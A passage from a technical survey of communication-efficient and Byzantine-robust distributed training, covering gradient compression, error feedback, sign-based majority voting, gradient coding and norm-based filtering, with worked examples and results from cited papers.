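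With K = 1 local step per round, this is ordinary SGD. If K is so large that every worker finishes training before replying, the method becomes the one-round method, with the same bias. Suppose one worker has the loss ½(w − 4)² and another has (3/2)(w − 6)². The average loss is smallest at w = 5.5, because the second loss is three times as steep. If both workers train to the end in every round, they send 4 and 6, and the master's average stays at 5. Smaller values of K give results between 5 and 5.5. More local steps save communication, but they can move the model away from the minimum of the average loss when the workers' data differ.

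Recent methods for training language models over the internet still build on this idea. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) describes DiLoCo and related methods as adaptations of federated averaging that synchronize far less often. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the synchronization schedule.

### Making each message shorter

The other way to save communication is to compress each vector x before sending it. Some compressors send only a few entries:

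- Top-k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
- Rand-k keeps k entries chosen at random. In its unbiased form, it also multiplies them by d/k to make up for the missing ones.

Other methods send every entry at lower precision. The simplest sends only signs, and a better version multiplies the signs by the average absolute value of the entries. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) uses random rounding. A worker sends the length ‖x‖ and, for each entry, its sign and the ratio |xᵢ|/‖x‖ rounded to a multiple of 1/s. The worker rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

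The table shows what each compressor does to x = (5, −3, 1, 1), which has Euclidean length 6 and takes 128 bits uncompressed. For the random compressors, it gives one possible result and the average error.

| Compressor | Result | Squared error / ‖x‖² | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | (5, −3, 0, 0) | 6% | 68 |
| Rand-2, not rescaled | (0, −3, 0, 1) | 50% | 64 |
| Rand-2, rescaled | (0, −6, 0, 2) | 100% | 64 |
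| Signs | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 56% | 4 |
| Scaled signs | (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 31% | 36 |
| QSGD with s = 2 | (6, −3, 0, 3) | 17% | 44 |

A compressor C has compression factor δ if, for every vector x,

‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖x‖²

on average over any random choices. Top-k has δ = k/d, so for top-2 in the example δ is only 0.5, although 94% of the squared length survived. The worst case for top-k is a vector whose entries all have the same size. For scaled signs, Ghosh and colleagues give a value that depends on the vector, ‖x‖₁²/(d‖x‖²), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. It is 0.69 in the example but only 1/d if a single entry holds the whole vector. Letters vary here too. Beznosikov and colleagues write δ for the reciprocal, so their top-k has δ = d/k, and COMRADE's compression factor is ρ.

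A compressor is unbiased if its output equals x on average. Rescaled rand-k and QSGD are unbiased, while top-k and signs are biased. The error of an unbiased compressor is usually measured by a number ω such that the average squared error is at most ω‖x‖². *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) gives ω = d/k − 1 for rand-k. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024) note in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* that dividing the output by ω + 1 turns any unbiased compressor into a biased one with δ = 1/(ω + 1). For rand-k, this undoes the rescaling and gives δ = k/d, the same as for top-k.

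On typical vectors, top-k does much better than that shared value suggests. Beznosikov and colleagues calculated that, for 100,000 independent normally distributed entries, top-5 preserves about 18 times as much of the squared length as rand-5. On gradients from small regression problems, the advantage was three to five times. But rand-k doesn't require workers to send positions, and its errors partly cancel when many workers choose different entries. Even then, the remaining error can be large. If 100 workers hold the same gradient and each sends a random 1% of it, ω is 99, and the average of their messages has a squared error of 0.99 times the gradient's squared length.

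Alistarh and colleagues prove that QSGD can send about 2.8 bits per entry instead of 32 while at most doubling the variance. Doubling the variance can double the number of rounds, which would leave a total saving of about 5.7-fold. At its most compressed setting, QSGD sends about √d log₂ d bits for d parameters, or roughly a million bits for a billion parameters, but the variance can grow by a factor of √d, about 32,000. Any method that keeps the increase in variance to a constant factor must send a number of bits proportional to d. In their experiments with 16 graphics processors, QSGD cut the communication time for one image classifier to a quarter, and the classifier reached its top accuracy 2.5 times as fast.

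The master can also compress its broadcast. Rammal and colleagues give each direction its own compression factor δ, and their bound on the number of rounds grows with the product of the two factors' reciprocals. With δ = 0.1 in both directions, the bound is 100 times as large as without compression. Compression errors also make honest workers' messages differ more from one another, which makes Byzantine workers harder to detect.

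### How biased compression can fail

Biased compressors can make training go wrong even when every worker is honest. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy et al., 2019) gives an example with one parameter w between −1 and 1 and the loss w/4. The stochastic gradient is 4 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾, so it averages ¼ and SGD correctly lowers w on average. But three quarters of the signs are negative, so a method that uses only the signs raises w on average. Adding workers does not help, because about 75 of 100 honest workers would send a minus sign and a majority vote would be wrong almost every time.

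That failure comes from noise, but using only the signs of gradients can fail even when the gradients are exact. Suppose the loss is |w₁ − w₂| + ½|w₁ + w₂|, which is smallest at (0, 0), and training starts at (1, 1). As long as w₁ + w₂ is positive, the gradient is either (1.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 1.5). Their signs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so every step raises one parameter by as much as it lowers the other. The sum therefore stays at 2 whatever the step sizes, and the parameters never reach (0, 0).

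Beznosikov and colleagues construct a similar failure for top-1 with three workers. At w = (2, 2, 2), their gradients are (−11, 9, 9), (9, −11, 9) and (9, 9, −11). The average is about 2.3 in every coordinate, so the master should lower all three parameters towards the minimum at zero. But each worker sends only its −11, which makes the average about −3.7, and the master raises them. The same happens in every later round, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameters grow by 18% per round without limit.

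### Error feedback

Error feedback repairs much of this damage by having each worker remember what compression left out. Worker i stores an error vector eᵢ, which starts at zero. In each round:

1. It adds its new step to the stored error: pᵢ = ηgᵢ + eᵢ.
2. It sends C(pᵢ).
3. It stores what is missing: eᵢ = pᵢ − C(pᵢ).

The messages already include the step size η, and the master subtracts their average from w. Suppose ηg is (3, 2) in every round and the worker uses top-1.

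| Round | New step plus stored error | Sent | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (6, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |

Without error feedback, the worker would send (3, 0) every time and the second parameter would never change. With error feedback, the messages add up to (9, 8) after four rounds, compared with (12, 8) for uncompressed steps. The worker still stores the missing (3, 0), so that part of the update is only delayed.

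Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the delay stays bounded. If gradients have an average squared length of at most σ², the stored error has an average squared length of at most 4(1 − δ)η²σ²/δ². For δ = 0.01, this allows a stored error up to about 200 times as long as an ordinary step. On smooth losses, SGD with error feedback still converges at the same rate as ordinary SGD once the number of rounds is well above 1/δ², which is 10,000 here. Their sign-based version scales the signs, because plain signs lose the vector's length and so have no fixed δ. It matched the accuracy of SGD in their image classification experiments.

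Those proofs are for a single worker, and heterogeneity can still prevent exact convergence when there are several. Thomsen and colleagues take two workers with the losses ½w² − w and ½w² + w, whose average is smallest at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the errors of a compressor with δ = 0.75 can make w alternate between about 0.026 and −0.026 forever. This happens because the individual gradients at w = 0 are −1 and 1, so the workers keep compressing large vectors even when the model is already at the minimum.

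A newer variant, EF21, avoids this by compressing changes. The master and worker i both keep an estimate hᵢ of that worker's gradient. The worker sends C(∇Fᵢ(w) − hᵢ), both add it to hᵢ, and the master steps along the average of the estimates. As the model settles, the gradients stop changing, so the differences and their compression errors shrink to zero. Thomsen and colleagues prove that EF21 converges for strongly convex losses even when the workers' minima differ, and that its best guaranteed rate does not depend on the number of workers.

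Both versions need workers that take part in more than one round. A phone that joins only one round never sends what it stored, so error feedback suits data centres and groups of hospitals better than large populations of phones.

Workers can combine shorter messages with fewer rounds. For example, SparseLoCo adds error feedback, sparse messages and quantization to local steps. For the model with a billion parameters, sending the largest 1% of entries after every 100 local steps would cut the upload time from 37 days to about ten minutes, if neither change slowed training.

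## Why saving communication and tolerating Byzantine workers are studied together

Ghosh and colleagues note that most researchers have worked on either saving communication or tolerating Byzantine workers. In 2024, Rammal and colleagues counted only five earlier papers that addressed both. The argument for studying them together is that the same systems tend to have both problems and the usual solutions interfere with each other. Workers could instead check each other's results, but that takes a lot of extra computation and communication.

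### Do the same systems have both problems?

Ghosh and colleagues give federated learning as the clearest case. The workers are often people's phones, so every upload uses bandwidth that the phone's owner pays for, and the owner may be malicious. Both problems arise because the phones belong to other people. The same is true when volunteers lend their computers to train a shared model. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) see a high risk of Byzantine workers in that setting in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*.

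Adding workers increases both the number of messages sent to the master and the chance that at least one machine fails. If each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong result in a given round, at least one result will be wrong in about 1% of rounds with ten machines and about 63% with a thousand.

The operator of a well-run data centre has little reason to fear that its machines will collude, because it controls them all and can replace any that misbehave. It may still need to save communication, even though its links are fast. In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a large image classifier on 45 rented Amazon machines and measured 28 seconds of communication and 1.6 seconds of computation per round.

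By contrast, a group of hospitals may worry that one member's system has been hacked but have no need for compression. If they train the digit-reading network with 199,210 parameters, a full gradient takes less than a tenth of a second to upload at 100 megabits per second. Both problems are serious mainly when many machines with different owners train a large model. Even then, if compressors and robust rules worked well together, the operator could simply add one of each.

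### What compression does to a robust rule

Robust rules work best when honest messages are close together, and random compression drives them apart. Suppose every honest worker holds exactly the same gradient g. Each worker compresses it with rescaled rand-k. An entry gⱼ then arrives as (d/k)gⱼ with probability k/d and as zero otherwise. Its average is gⱼ, and its variance is

(k/d) · (d/k)² gⱼ² − gⱼ² = (d/k − 1) gⱼ²

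The variance of a message, summed over all entries, is (d/k − 1)‖g‖². With k = d/100, this is 99‖g‖², so an honest message is typically at a distance of about 10‖g‖ from g, even though the honest workers all have the same gradient g.

Even with the smallest possible κ, f/(m − 2f), this bounds a robust rule's squared error only by 99‖g‖² · f/(m − 2f). If the bound exceeds ‖g‖², it doesn't rule out an update that is zero or points the wrong way. Ruling these out requires m − 2f > 99f, or m > 101f. For other values of k, the condition is m > (d/k + 1)f.

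| Share of entries sent | Spread of identical gradients | Condition for a useful guarantee | Byzantine fraction must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | m > 2f | 50% |
| 1/2 | ‖g‖² | m > 3f | 33% |
| 1/10 | 9‖g‖² | m > 11f | 9% |
| 1/100 | 99‖g‖² | m > 101f | 1% |

These numbers ignore constant factors. With the κ proven for the trimmed mean, which is about six times the best possible value when attackers are few, the last condition becomes roughly m > 600f. The calculation also gives only an upper bound on the error, so training may still succeed when the condition does not hold.

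With coordinate-wise rules, though, a simple example shows how training can fail. Suppose 100 honest workers all have the value 1 in some coordinate, and each sends 1% of its entries, scaled up by 100. On average, the master receives one value of 100 in that coordinate and 99 zeros, so the median is zero. A trimmed mean that guards against ten Byzantine workers removes the ten largest values and almost always returns zero too. The same happens in every coordinate, so the model stops learning without any attack. With 1,000 workers and only one value trimmed at each end, about ten values of 100 arrive, nine remain after trimming, and the trimmed mean is about 0.9.

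If the master ignored the zeros and used only the values that workers sent, then with 100 workers it would have about one value per coordinate. An honest majority among the workers does not ensure an honest majority among so few values. Alternatively, all workers could send the values at the same randomly chosen positions, so that identical gradients would produce identical messages.

### Evidence from naive combinations

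This noise does much less harm to plain averaging. Zhu and Ling (2021) prove in *BROADCAST* that if all workers are honest, unbiased compression does not raise the error floor of averaging. It only requires a smaller step size, up to ten times smaller if workers send a tenth of their entries. The compression errors have zero mean, so they largely cancel across rounds. With Byzantine workers and the geometric median, the bound on the error floor gains a term proportional to (d/k − 1) times the squared length of the stochastic gradients. Zhu and Ling attribute this to the bias of robust rules, whose errors need not cancel.

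The experiments on this combination used 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers to train logistic regression on two datasets, one with 54 features and one with 112. Honest workers sent a random 10% of their gradient entries, and the master took the geometric median. By the table above, the guarantee would need more than 220 workers. Compression made the results worse when attackers added random noise to the average honest gradient. With compression, errors were large when attackers sent −3 times that average, or vectors that would cancel the honest ones in an uncompressed sum.

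The experiments also give good evidence that compression noise was the cause. The method with the large errors had workers compress their gradients. Another method differed only in having them compress changes relative to earlier messages, which reduced the noise, and it withstood all three attacks about as well as its uncompressed counterpart. However, the models were tiny, so these tests do not show how large the effect is for a neural network.

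Better methods can remove some of the conflict. Rammal and colleagues compare their methods with the earlier Byz-VR-MARINA for the case where honest workers' disagreement grows with the gradient (B > 0). Under Byz-VR-MARINA's guarantee, sending 1% of the entries could reduce the tolerable Byzantine fraction to a hundredth of its uncompressed value. Under the new methods' guarantees, the tolerable fraction does not depend on compression. The penalty therefore came from the earlier method or its analysis, not from the problem itself.

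The bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for their own combined method still contains some interaction between compression and Byzantine workers. If B = 0, compression slows training, Byzantine workers determine the error floor, and the two effects add up. If B > 0, Byzantine workers also enlarge the compression term by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²). Gupta and colleagues describe this as the two problems amplifying each other, but their theorem requires κB² to be at most 1/7, so the factor is never more than 7/6. In their experiments, however, attackers did add more rounds when workers sent fewer entries.

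### Asking only some of the workers

The master can also save communication by asking a random sample of workers in each round, as systems that train on phones do. This changes the threat, because a small sample can contain a Byzantine majority even if the whole population has few Byzantine workers. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the master samples five. The probability of drawing at least three Byzantine workers is

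[C(10,3)·C(90,2) + C(10,4)·C(90,1) + C(10,5)] / C(100,5) = 499,752 / 75,287,520 ≈ 0.66%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That means six or seven rounds in a thousand, and the chance of getting through a thousand rounds without one is about 0.1%. A single such round can be enough to ruin training, since a Byzantine majority can make the median any value it likes.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how large the sample must be. To keep an honest majority in all T rounds with probability P, it is enough to sample about

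ln(4T/(1 − P)) / D + 2 workers, where D = −½ ln(4α(1 − α))

For 500 rounds and P = 99%, this gives 26 workers if 10% are Byzantine, 57 if 20% are, and about 600 if 40% are. The formula does not depend on the population size, so 26 workers are enough whether the master draws them from a thousand phones or a million. For 10,000 rounds, the number rises only from 26 to 32. Phone systems that use 50 to 5,000 devices per round are therefore safe from a Byzantine majority at α = 0.1, but the smaller ones are not at α = 0.4.

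An honest majority alone does not make the result accurate. In one experiment with 150 workers, 15 of them Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues sampled 26 workers per round and set the robust rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine workers (42%) in each sample. The smallest possible κ is 0.125 for 15 Byzantine workers out of 150 and 2.75 for 11 out of 26, so the guaranteed error floor is 22 times as high. Larger samples lower the floor, with diminishing returns. If 200 of 1,000 workers are Byzantine, sampling 186 gives an error of the same order as sampling all 1,000.

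Allouah and colleagues also trained a network to read handwritten characters with 30 Byzantine workers out of 150. Training failed when the master sampled fewer than 30 workers. The formula gives a minimum of 57, which was higher than necessary here.

### Surviving a Byzantine majority

Malinovsky and colleagues designed a method for samples that may have a Byzantine majority. The master keeps an estimate h of the gradient and limits how far one round can change it:

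1. With a small probability p, the master asks a larger group of workers for full gradients and combines them with a robust rule to get a new h.
2. In all other rounds, it asks a small sample for the change in their gradients since the previous parameters. Workers may compress this change.
3. If a change is longer than a limit λ, the master shortens it to length λ. This is called clipping.
4. The master combines the clipped changes with a robust rule and adds the result to h.

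The limit λ is proportional to the distance that the model has just moved. If an honest worker's uncompressed gradient change is at most L times this distance, the main theorem sets λ to twice that bound. With L = 10 and a move of 0.01, λ is 0.2, so even a sample made up entirely of Byzantine workers can shift h by only about 0.2. The limit shrinks as the model settles.

The rounds with full gradients still need an honest majority. If ten workers in the population are Byzantine, any group of more than 20 has one. These rounds must also be rare to save communication, but the guaranteed error floor for heterogeneous data grows in proportion to 1/p. With p = 0.01, it is about 100 times as high as with p = 1. Allouah and colleagues criticize the method for this reason and prefer to sample enough workers in every round.

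Malinovsky and colleagues tested clipping with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, all with the same data. The master sampled four workers per round, which gives a Byzantine majority in about 3% of rounds. Byzantine workers behaved honestly until they had a majority and then sent the vector pointing back to the starting parameters. Training stayed stuck near the start without clipping, but with clipping it converged to the exact solution and needed less total computation than using all 20 workers every round.

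They then added clipping to a momentum method for neural networks. When each worker had different data, no robust rule they tested withstood this attack unless the master also clipped. Under three other attacks, the clipped version did about as well as the unclipped one or better. They have no proof for the clipped version.

### What local steps do to honest messages

Local steps can save communication and make honest messages more alike at the same time. A pseudo-gradient from K small steps is roughly the sum of K stochastic gradients. When each stochastic gradient has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/K. Leaving out constants, Allouah and colleagues prove an error floor of

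κ(σ²/K + G²)

for B = 0, where G² bounds the disagreement due to heterogeneity. If σ² is 100 and G² is 1, the sum in brackets falls from 101 with one local step to 11 with ten and to 2 with 100. More local steps cannot bring it below 1.

Each worker's model also drifts towards its own data during the local steps, which makes honest workers' messages differ more. In an earlier analysis by other researchers, the error floor grew in proportion to K. Allouah and colleagues avoid this by making the step size proportional to 1/K, which keeps the drift small enough to vanish from the final error.

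With this choice, however, K local steps together move the model no further than about one ordinary step. The theorem therefore shows that local steps reduce the harm from noise, but not that one round with K steps can replace K rounds. To get the large savings in communication that people hope for from local steps, the model has to move further between messages, which brings back the drift.

In experiments with 150 workers, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks, on handwritten characters with 30 Byzantine workers and on CIFAR-10 with 15. At K = 35, each honest worker also computed seven times as many gradients per round, so larger batches might have helped similarly.

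### Repeating the computation

With a robust rule, the master guesses which messages to trust. The classical alternative is state machine replication, in which several machines run the same program and agree on each result. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways to use it for training and reject both. In the first, the machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update. Every machine must then receive the sample and repeat a heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of sharing the work. In the second, the machines agree only on an update that one of them has proposed, so they cannot tell whether it was computed from real data.

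Gradient coding is a compromise in which several workers, but not all, process each share of the data. Chen, Wang and colleagues use it in their system, DRACO, to recover the exact sum of the gradients. They prove that exact recovery requires workers to compute each gradient at least 2f + 1 times on average. With only 2f copies, there could be as many false reports as honest ones.

The simplest version of DRACO divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. All workers in a group compute the same sum of gradients, and the master takes the majority value. With 99 workers and f = 5, there are nine groups of 11. A second version arranges the shares of data in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 neighbouring shares. Each worker sends one weighted combination of its gradients, and the master uses a Fourier transform to find the false messages and reconstruct the sum. In both versions, training produces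 the same model as it would without an attack, so Byzantine workers cause no error floor, however much the shares of data differ.

Each upload is as long as an ordinary gradient, so the extra traffic comes mainly from copying the data. With f = 10, every worker needs 21 shares of the data instead of one, and computation rises by the same factor. In the extreme case of seven Byzantine workers out of 15, every worker must process the whole batch, so the 15 machines together do only as much useful work as one.

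Chen and colleagues measured these times on their 45 rented workers, five of which were Byzantine. The table gives the average seconds per round for the large image classifier.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
| DRACO, circle | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75 |
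| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |

DRACO was more than three times as fast as the geometric median, but the comparison favors DRACO because the master spent 212 seconds computing the geometric median. A coordinate-wise median, which Chen and colleagues did not test, takes far less computation. DRACO took only 2.3 times as long as plain averaging, although it spent about 13 times as long on computation, because communication took up most of each round. If compression cut all communication times to 1% of their measured values, plain averaging would take about 2 seconds and DRACO with groups about 29. Repetition therefore seems to slow training least, relative to plain averaging, in systems that have not yet reduced their communication.

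### Combining repetition with robust rules

Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, use less repetition and keep the robust rule. In their method, LAD, every worker stores the whole dataset, divided into m shares. In each round, the master randomly assigns c shares to each worker, which sends the average of their gradients. Workers with overlapping shares send more similar messages. If the gradients of individual shares have a spread of at most G², the expected squared distance between an honest message and the overall average is at most

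G² (m − c) / (c(m − 1))

With m = 100, this is 0.09G² for 10 shares per worker and 0.04G² for 20. It is zero when every worker processes all 100.

Li and colleagues tested LAD on a linear regression with 100 parameters and 100 data points, one per share. Twenty of the 100 workers were Byzantine and multiplied their messages by −2. DRACO needs 41 shares per worker in this case. LAD came very close to DRACO's result with 20 shares per worker, or about half the computation.

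They also tested Com-LAD, a version with compression. In this test, 30 workers were Byzantine, each worker processed three shares, and honest workers sent 30 of their 100 entries, chosen at random. Com-LAD with the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing did better than both the same rule without repetition and the method by Ghosh and colleagues that discards the longest messages. Without the mixing, Com-LAD did slightly worse than that method.

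The theorem for Com-LAD does not cover this experiment. With these settings, it requires κ to be below about 0.003, but no rule can have a κ below 0.75 when 30 of 100 workers are Byzantine. Repetition also cannot remove compression noise. Even if every worker processed all the data, the honest workers would compute identical gradients but send different messages because the compression is random, as in the earlier derivation.

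Li and colleagues left DRACO out of the compressed test because they consider it incompatible with compression. That is true if workers compress independently, since honest messages in a group would no longer match. DRACO's vote would presumably still work if all workers in a group used the same random seed.

Both methods require the operator to copy data freely between workers. That is possible in a data centre, or when volunteers train on public data, but not in federated learning.

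## Compressed messages with voting or filtering at the master

To protect itself, a master that receives compressed messages can count votes if workers send only signs. If workers may use any compressor, it can discard the messages with the largest norms or judge each message by how compression affects it.

### signSGD with majority vote

The method of Bernstein and colleagues repeats four steps:

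1. Each worker computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ and, if it uses momentum, updates a running average vᵢ ← μvᵢ + (1 − μ)gᵢ.
2. It sends the sign of each entry of vᵢ (or of gᵢ without momentum).
3. The master adds up the signs in each coordinate and broadcasts the sign of the total.
4. Every worker moves each parameter by η in the direction opposite to the winning sign.

Workers keep their own copies of the model, so the master never sends the parameters. Messages in both directions take one bit per parameter instead of 32.

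Each worker has one vote per coordinate, however large its values are. With an odd number of workers, the winning sign is also the sign of the coordinate-wise median, because the median is positive exactly when more than half of the values are. The vote therefore withstands huge values for the same reason the median does, and the master does not need to know f.

The convergence proof assumes that the loss has a lower bound F*, that its curvature is bounded in each coordinate, and that each entry of the stochastic gradient has bounded variance. It also makes a less common assumption, that the noise in each entry follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Each sign an honest worker sends is then right at least half the time, however small the gradient. Bernstein and colleagues checked the noise for three randomly chosen parameters of an image classifier and found it close to that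 shape.

Suppose training runs for T rounds with batches of T data points, and a fraction α < ½ of the workers are blind adversaries, which cannot see the gradients they distort. If G is the average over all rounds of ‖∇F‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, then

G² ≤ (4/T) · [ ‖σ‖₁ / ((1 − 2α)√m) + √(‖L‖₁ (F(w₀) − F*)) ]²

where ‖σ‖₁ adds up the standard deviations of the gradient entries and ‖L‖₁ the curvature bounds. Adversaries enlarge only the noise term, by a factor of 5 at α = 0.4. The batches are large, since 1,000 rounds require 1,000 data points per worker in each round.

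In practice, the savings were smaller than 32-fold. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, using 7 to 15 rented machines, communication was often about four times as fast as with a standard library. Training took about 25% less time, and the final accuracy was slightly lower. On a language model, training with the vote completed each pass over the data about three times as fast as training with the optimizer Adam, but the model learned less per pass, so the two methods were about level after two hours.

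In their next experiments, some of the seven machines were blind attackers that reversed their signs. The ImageNet classifier still learned with three attackers, although they had to lower the step size to keep training stable. On CIFAR-10, they compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected vectors and can guard against at most two attackers among seven workers. With more than two attackers, Multi-Krum failed completely, while the vote lost accuracy more gradually.

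The vote is still used to save communication. *SignMuon* (Mishra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the Muon optimizer to train language models with up to 1.56 billion parameters on eight GPUs. It had the best validation results among the sign-based optimizers compared.

### When the majority sign is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues raise two objections to the vote: it does not converge in general, and its guarantee covers only blind adversaries.

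The first objection rests on counterexamples by Karimireddy and colleagues. Besides the cases already described, they prove a general result for models such as linear regression, where each data point's gradient is a multiple of its input vector. If every input vector has the same pattern of signs or the opposite pattern, sign-based training with one data point per step almost never reaches the minimum, whatever the step sizes. Adding workers does not help, because each worker votes for one of these two patterns, so the majority vote is also one of them.

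These examples do not contradict the convergence theorem, because their noise does not have the single symmetric peak that the theorem assumes. Averaging over a larger batch makes the noise more symmetric, so the objection is weaker for large batches of similar data.

Larger batches do not help when workers' data differ. Suppose that, for one parameter, 60 honest workers have the exact gradient −1 and 40 have +3. The average is +0.6, but the vote is 60 to 40 for minus. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), workers instead send random signs with probabilities that depend on the entry's value. If a worker with entry g sends a plus with probability ½(1 + g/3), the expected vote is 60 to 40 for plus. But the scale, 3 here, must be at least as large as the largest possible entry. With a scale of 30, the expected vote is only 51 to 49, and three attackers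 can reverse it.

Guaranteed convergence rates also tend to be slow when workers hold different data. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) cites an earlier rate of T^(−1/8) for T rounds, so halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. The paper gives new guarantees for majority voting with momentum, but still assumes bounded gradients.

### Attackers that know the gradient

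Later work partly answers the second objection. Akoun and Meyer (2022), in *SignSGD*, and Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analyse colluding attackers that know the true gradient. Since a worker can send only signs, the worst such attackers can do is vote against the true sign in every coordinate. If each honest sign is right with probability p, the master receives (1 − α)mp correct votes on average. These form a majority if

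α < 1 − 1/(2p)

This limit is one half only if honest workers are always right. How often they are right depends on the size of the gradient entry relative to its noise. For normally distributed noise, the limits are:

| Gradient entry / standard deviation of its noise | Honest signs that are right | Tolerated Byzantine fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 49% |
| 1 | 84% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 28% |
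| 0.1 | 54% | 7% |

Bernstein and colleagues measured an image classifier trained with batches of 128 and found that every entry's ratio had fallen below 1.15 by about the 40th pass over the data. As the gradient approaches zero, p approaches one half and the tolerated fraction approaches zero. Larger batches only delay this.

Mengoli and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 27 workers. The attackers voted among themselves to estimate the gradient's signs, then all sent the opposite signs. With batches of 64, training failed once more than 33% of the workers were Byzantine. At 48%, it failed with batches of 256 but still worked with batches of 512. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the pattern fits the theory.

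Akoun and Meyer found that the vote with momentum could learn MNIST with close to 50% Byzantine workers almost as well as ordinary SGD. However, their attackers read the honest votes and then tried to produce a tie, which leaves a parameter unchanged. Attackers with more votes than they needed for a tie could have reversed the result instead.

Repeated computation can also protect the vote. In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (2019), several workers compute the same gradients and the system votes in two stages. One version tolerates Byzantine workers perfectly but, like DRACO, requires extra computation.

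### Discarding the longest messages

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a method that works with other compressors and against unrestricted attackers. In their method:

1. The master broadcasts the parameters wₜ.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient gᵢ on all its data and sends the compressed vector C(gᵢ).
3. The master sorts the messages by length and discards the longest fraction β, where β is larger than α.
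4. It averages the remaining messages and takes a step.

COMRADE, the distributed version of Newton's method, uses the same filter. Because β exceeds α, no false message that survives the filter can have a larger norm than the largest honest message.

Short false vectors do survive, but each can do only limited harm. The reversed updates in the COMRADE example show how much. If all honest workers send the same uncompressed gradient g and Byzantine workers send vectors just shorter than −g, the average is

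g · (1 − 2α − β)/(1 − β)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the average is 0.89g, so training slows by about a tenth. With β just above α, the average reverses direction once α exceeds one third, so the method cannot protect against every attack by a minority of workers.

Discarding more messages as a precaution makes the reversed-gradient attack more effective. Ghosh and colleagues suggest discarding more than half if the number of attackers is unknown, but when half are discarded (β = 0.5), the attack reverses the average's direction once attackers make up more than a quarter of the workers (α > 1/4).

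Compression adds a second source of error. By the definition of the compression factor δ, a compressed vector can be wrong by up to √(1 − δ) times the original length. If Byzantine workers run the compressor correctly, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error of the master's update is at most

‖∇F‖ · (√(1 − δ) + 2α)/(1 − β) + a term for the finite data

The term 2α comes from the worst surviving message, which is as long as the gradient and points the opposite way, so its error is twice the gradient's length. Training makes progress when the fraction multiplying ‖∇F‖ is below 1. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the fraction is 0.11 without compression, 0.86 at δ = 0.5 and 1.03 at δ = 0.25.

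In this version, workers also report the length of the uncompressed gradient, and the master sorts by the reported lengths. Unrestricted attackers could falsify these reports, so against them the master instead measures the lengths of the compressed vectors it receives. But compression also changes the lengths of honest vectors, so the order becomes less informative, and the √(1 − δ) term in the bound is multiplied by 1 + β.

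### The trade-off between compression and tolerance

The guarantee requires δ to exceed about 4α + 2β if attackers follow the compression rule, and about 4α + 4β if they do not. The theorems' full conditions are somewhat less strict.

| α | β | Attackers obey the compressor: approximate (full) limit on δ | Unrestricted attackers: approximate (full) limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.12) |
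| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.32 (0.29) | 0.44 (0.39) |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.62 (0.52) | 0.84 (0.68) |

Top-k has δ = k/d in the worst case. With 5% Byzantine workers, the approximate limits therefore require workers to send about a third of their entries, or nearly half if attackers are unrestricted. Sending 1% of the entries is far too little for the guarantee to apply. The constant in the error bound also becomes very large close to the limits.

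Scaled signs do better in this respect. For a vector whose entries follow a normal distribution around zero, their compression factor δ is 2/π, or about 0.64, which meets both conditions at α = 0.05. They take about one bit per entry, while sending 44% of the entries at full precision takes an average of about 14 bits per entry, plus the bits needed to give their positions. But δ is much lower for scaled signs when a few entries dominate the gradient.

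Once training has settled, the squared length of the gradient is at most of order

d² · [α²/n + (1 − δ)/n + 1/(mn)]

apart from logarithmic factors. Without compression the middle term disappears, and the rate matches the best possible one in α, n and m. Ghosh and colleagues point out that compression does not change the order of the error if δ is at least 1 − α². But for α = 0.1 that means δ ≥ 0.99, so top-k would have to keep 99% of the entries.

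With stronger compression, the middle term dominates. For m = 100, n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, which satisfy the conditions in the table, the three terms in brackets are 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, so compression makes the bound six times as large. The middle term does not shrink when more workers join, because the proof covers the case where all compression errors point the same way. At δ = 0.5 this term is 0.5/n, and one honest worker alone could reach an error of order 1/n.

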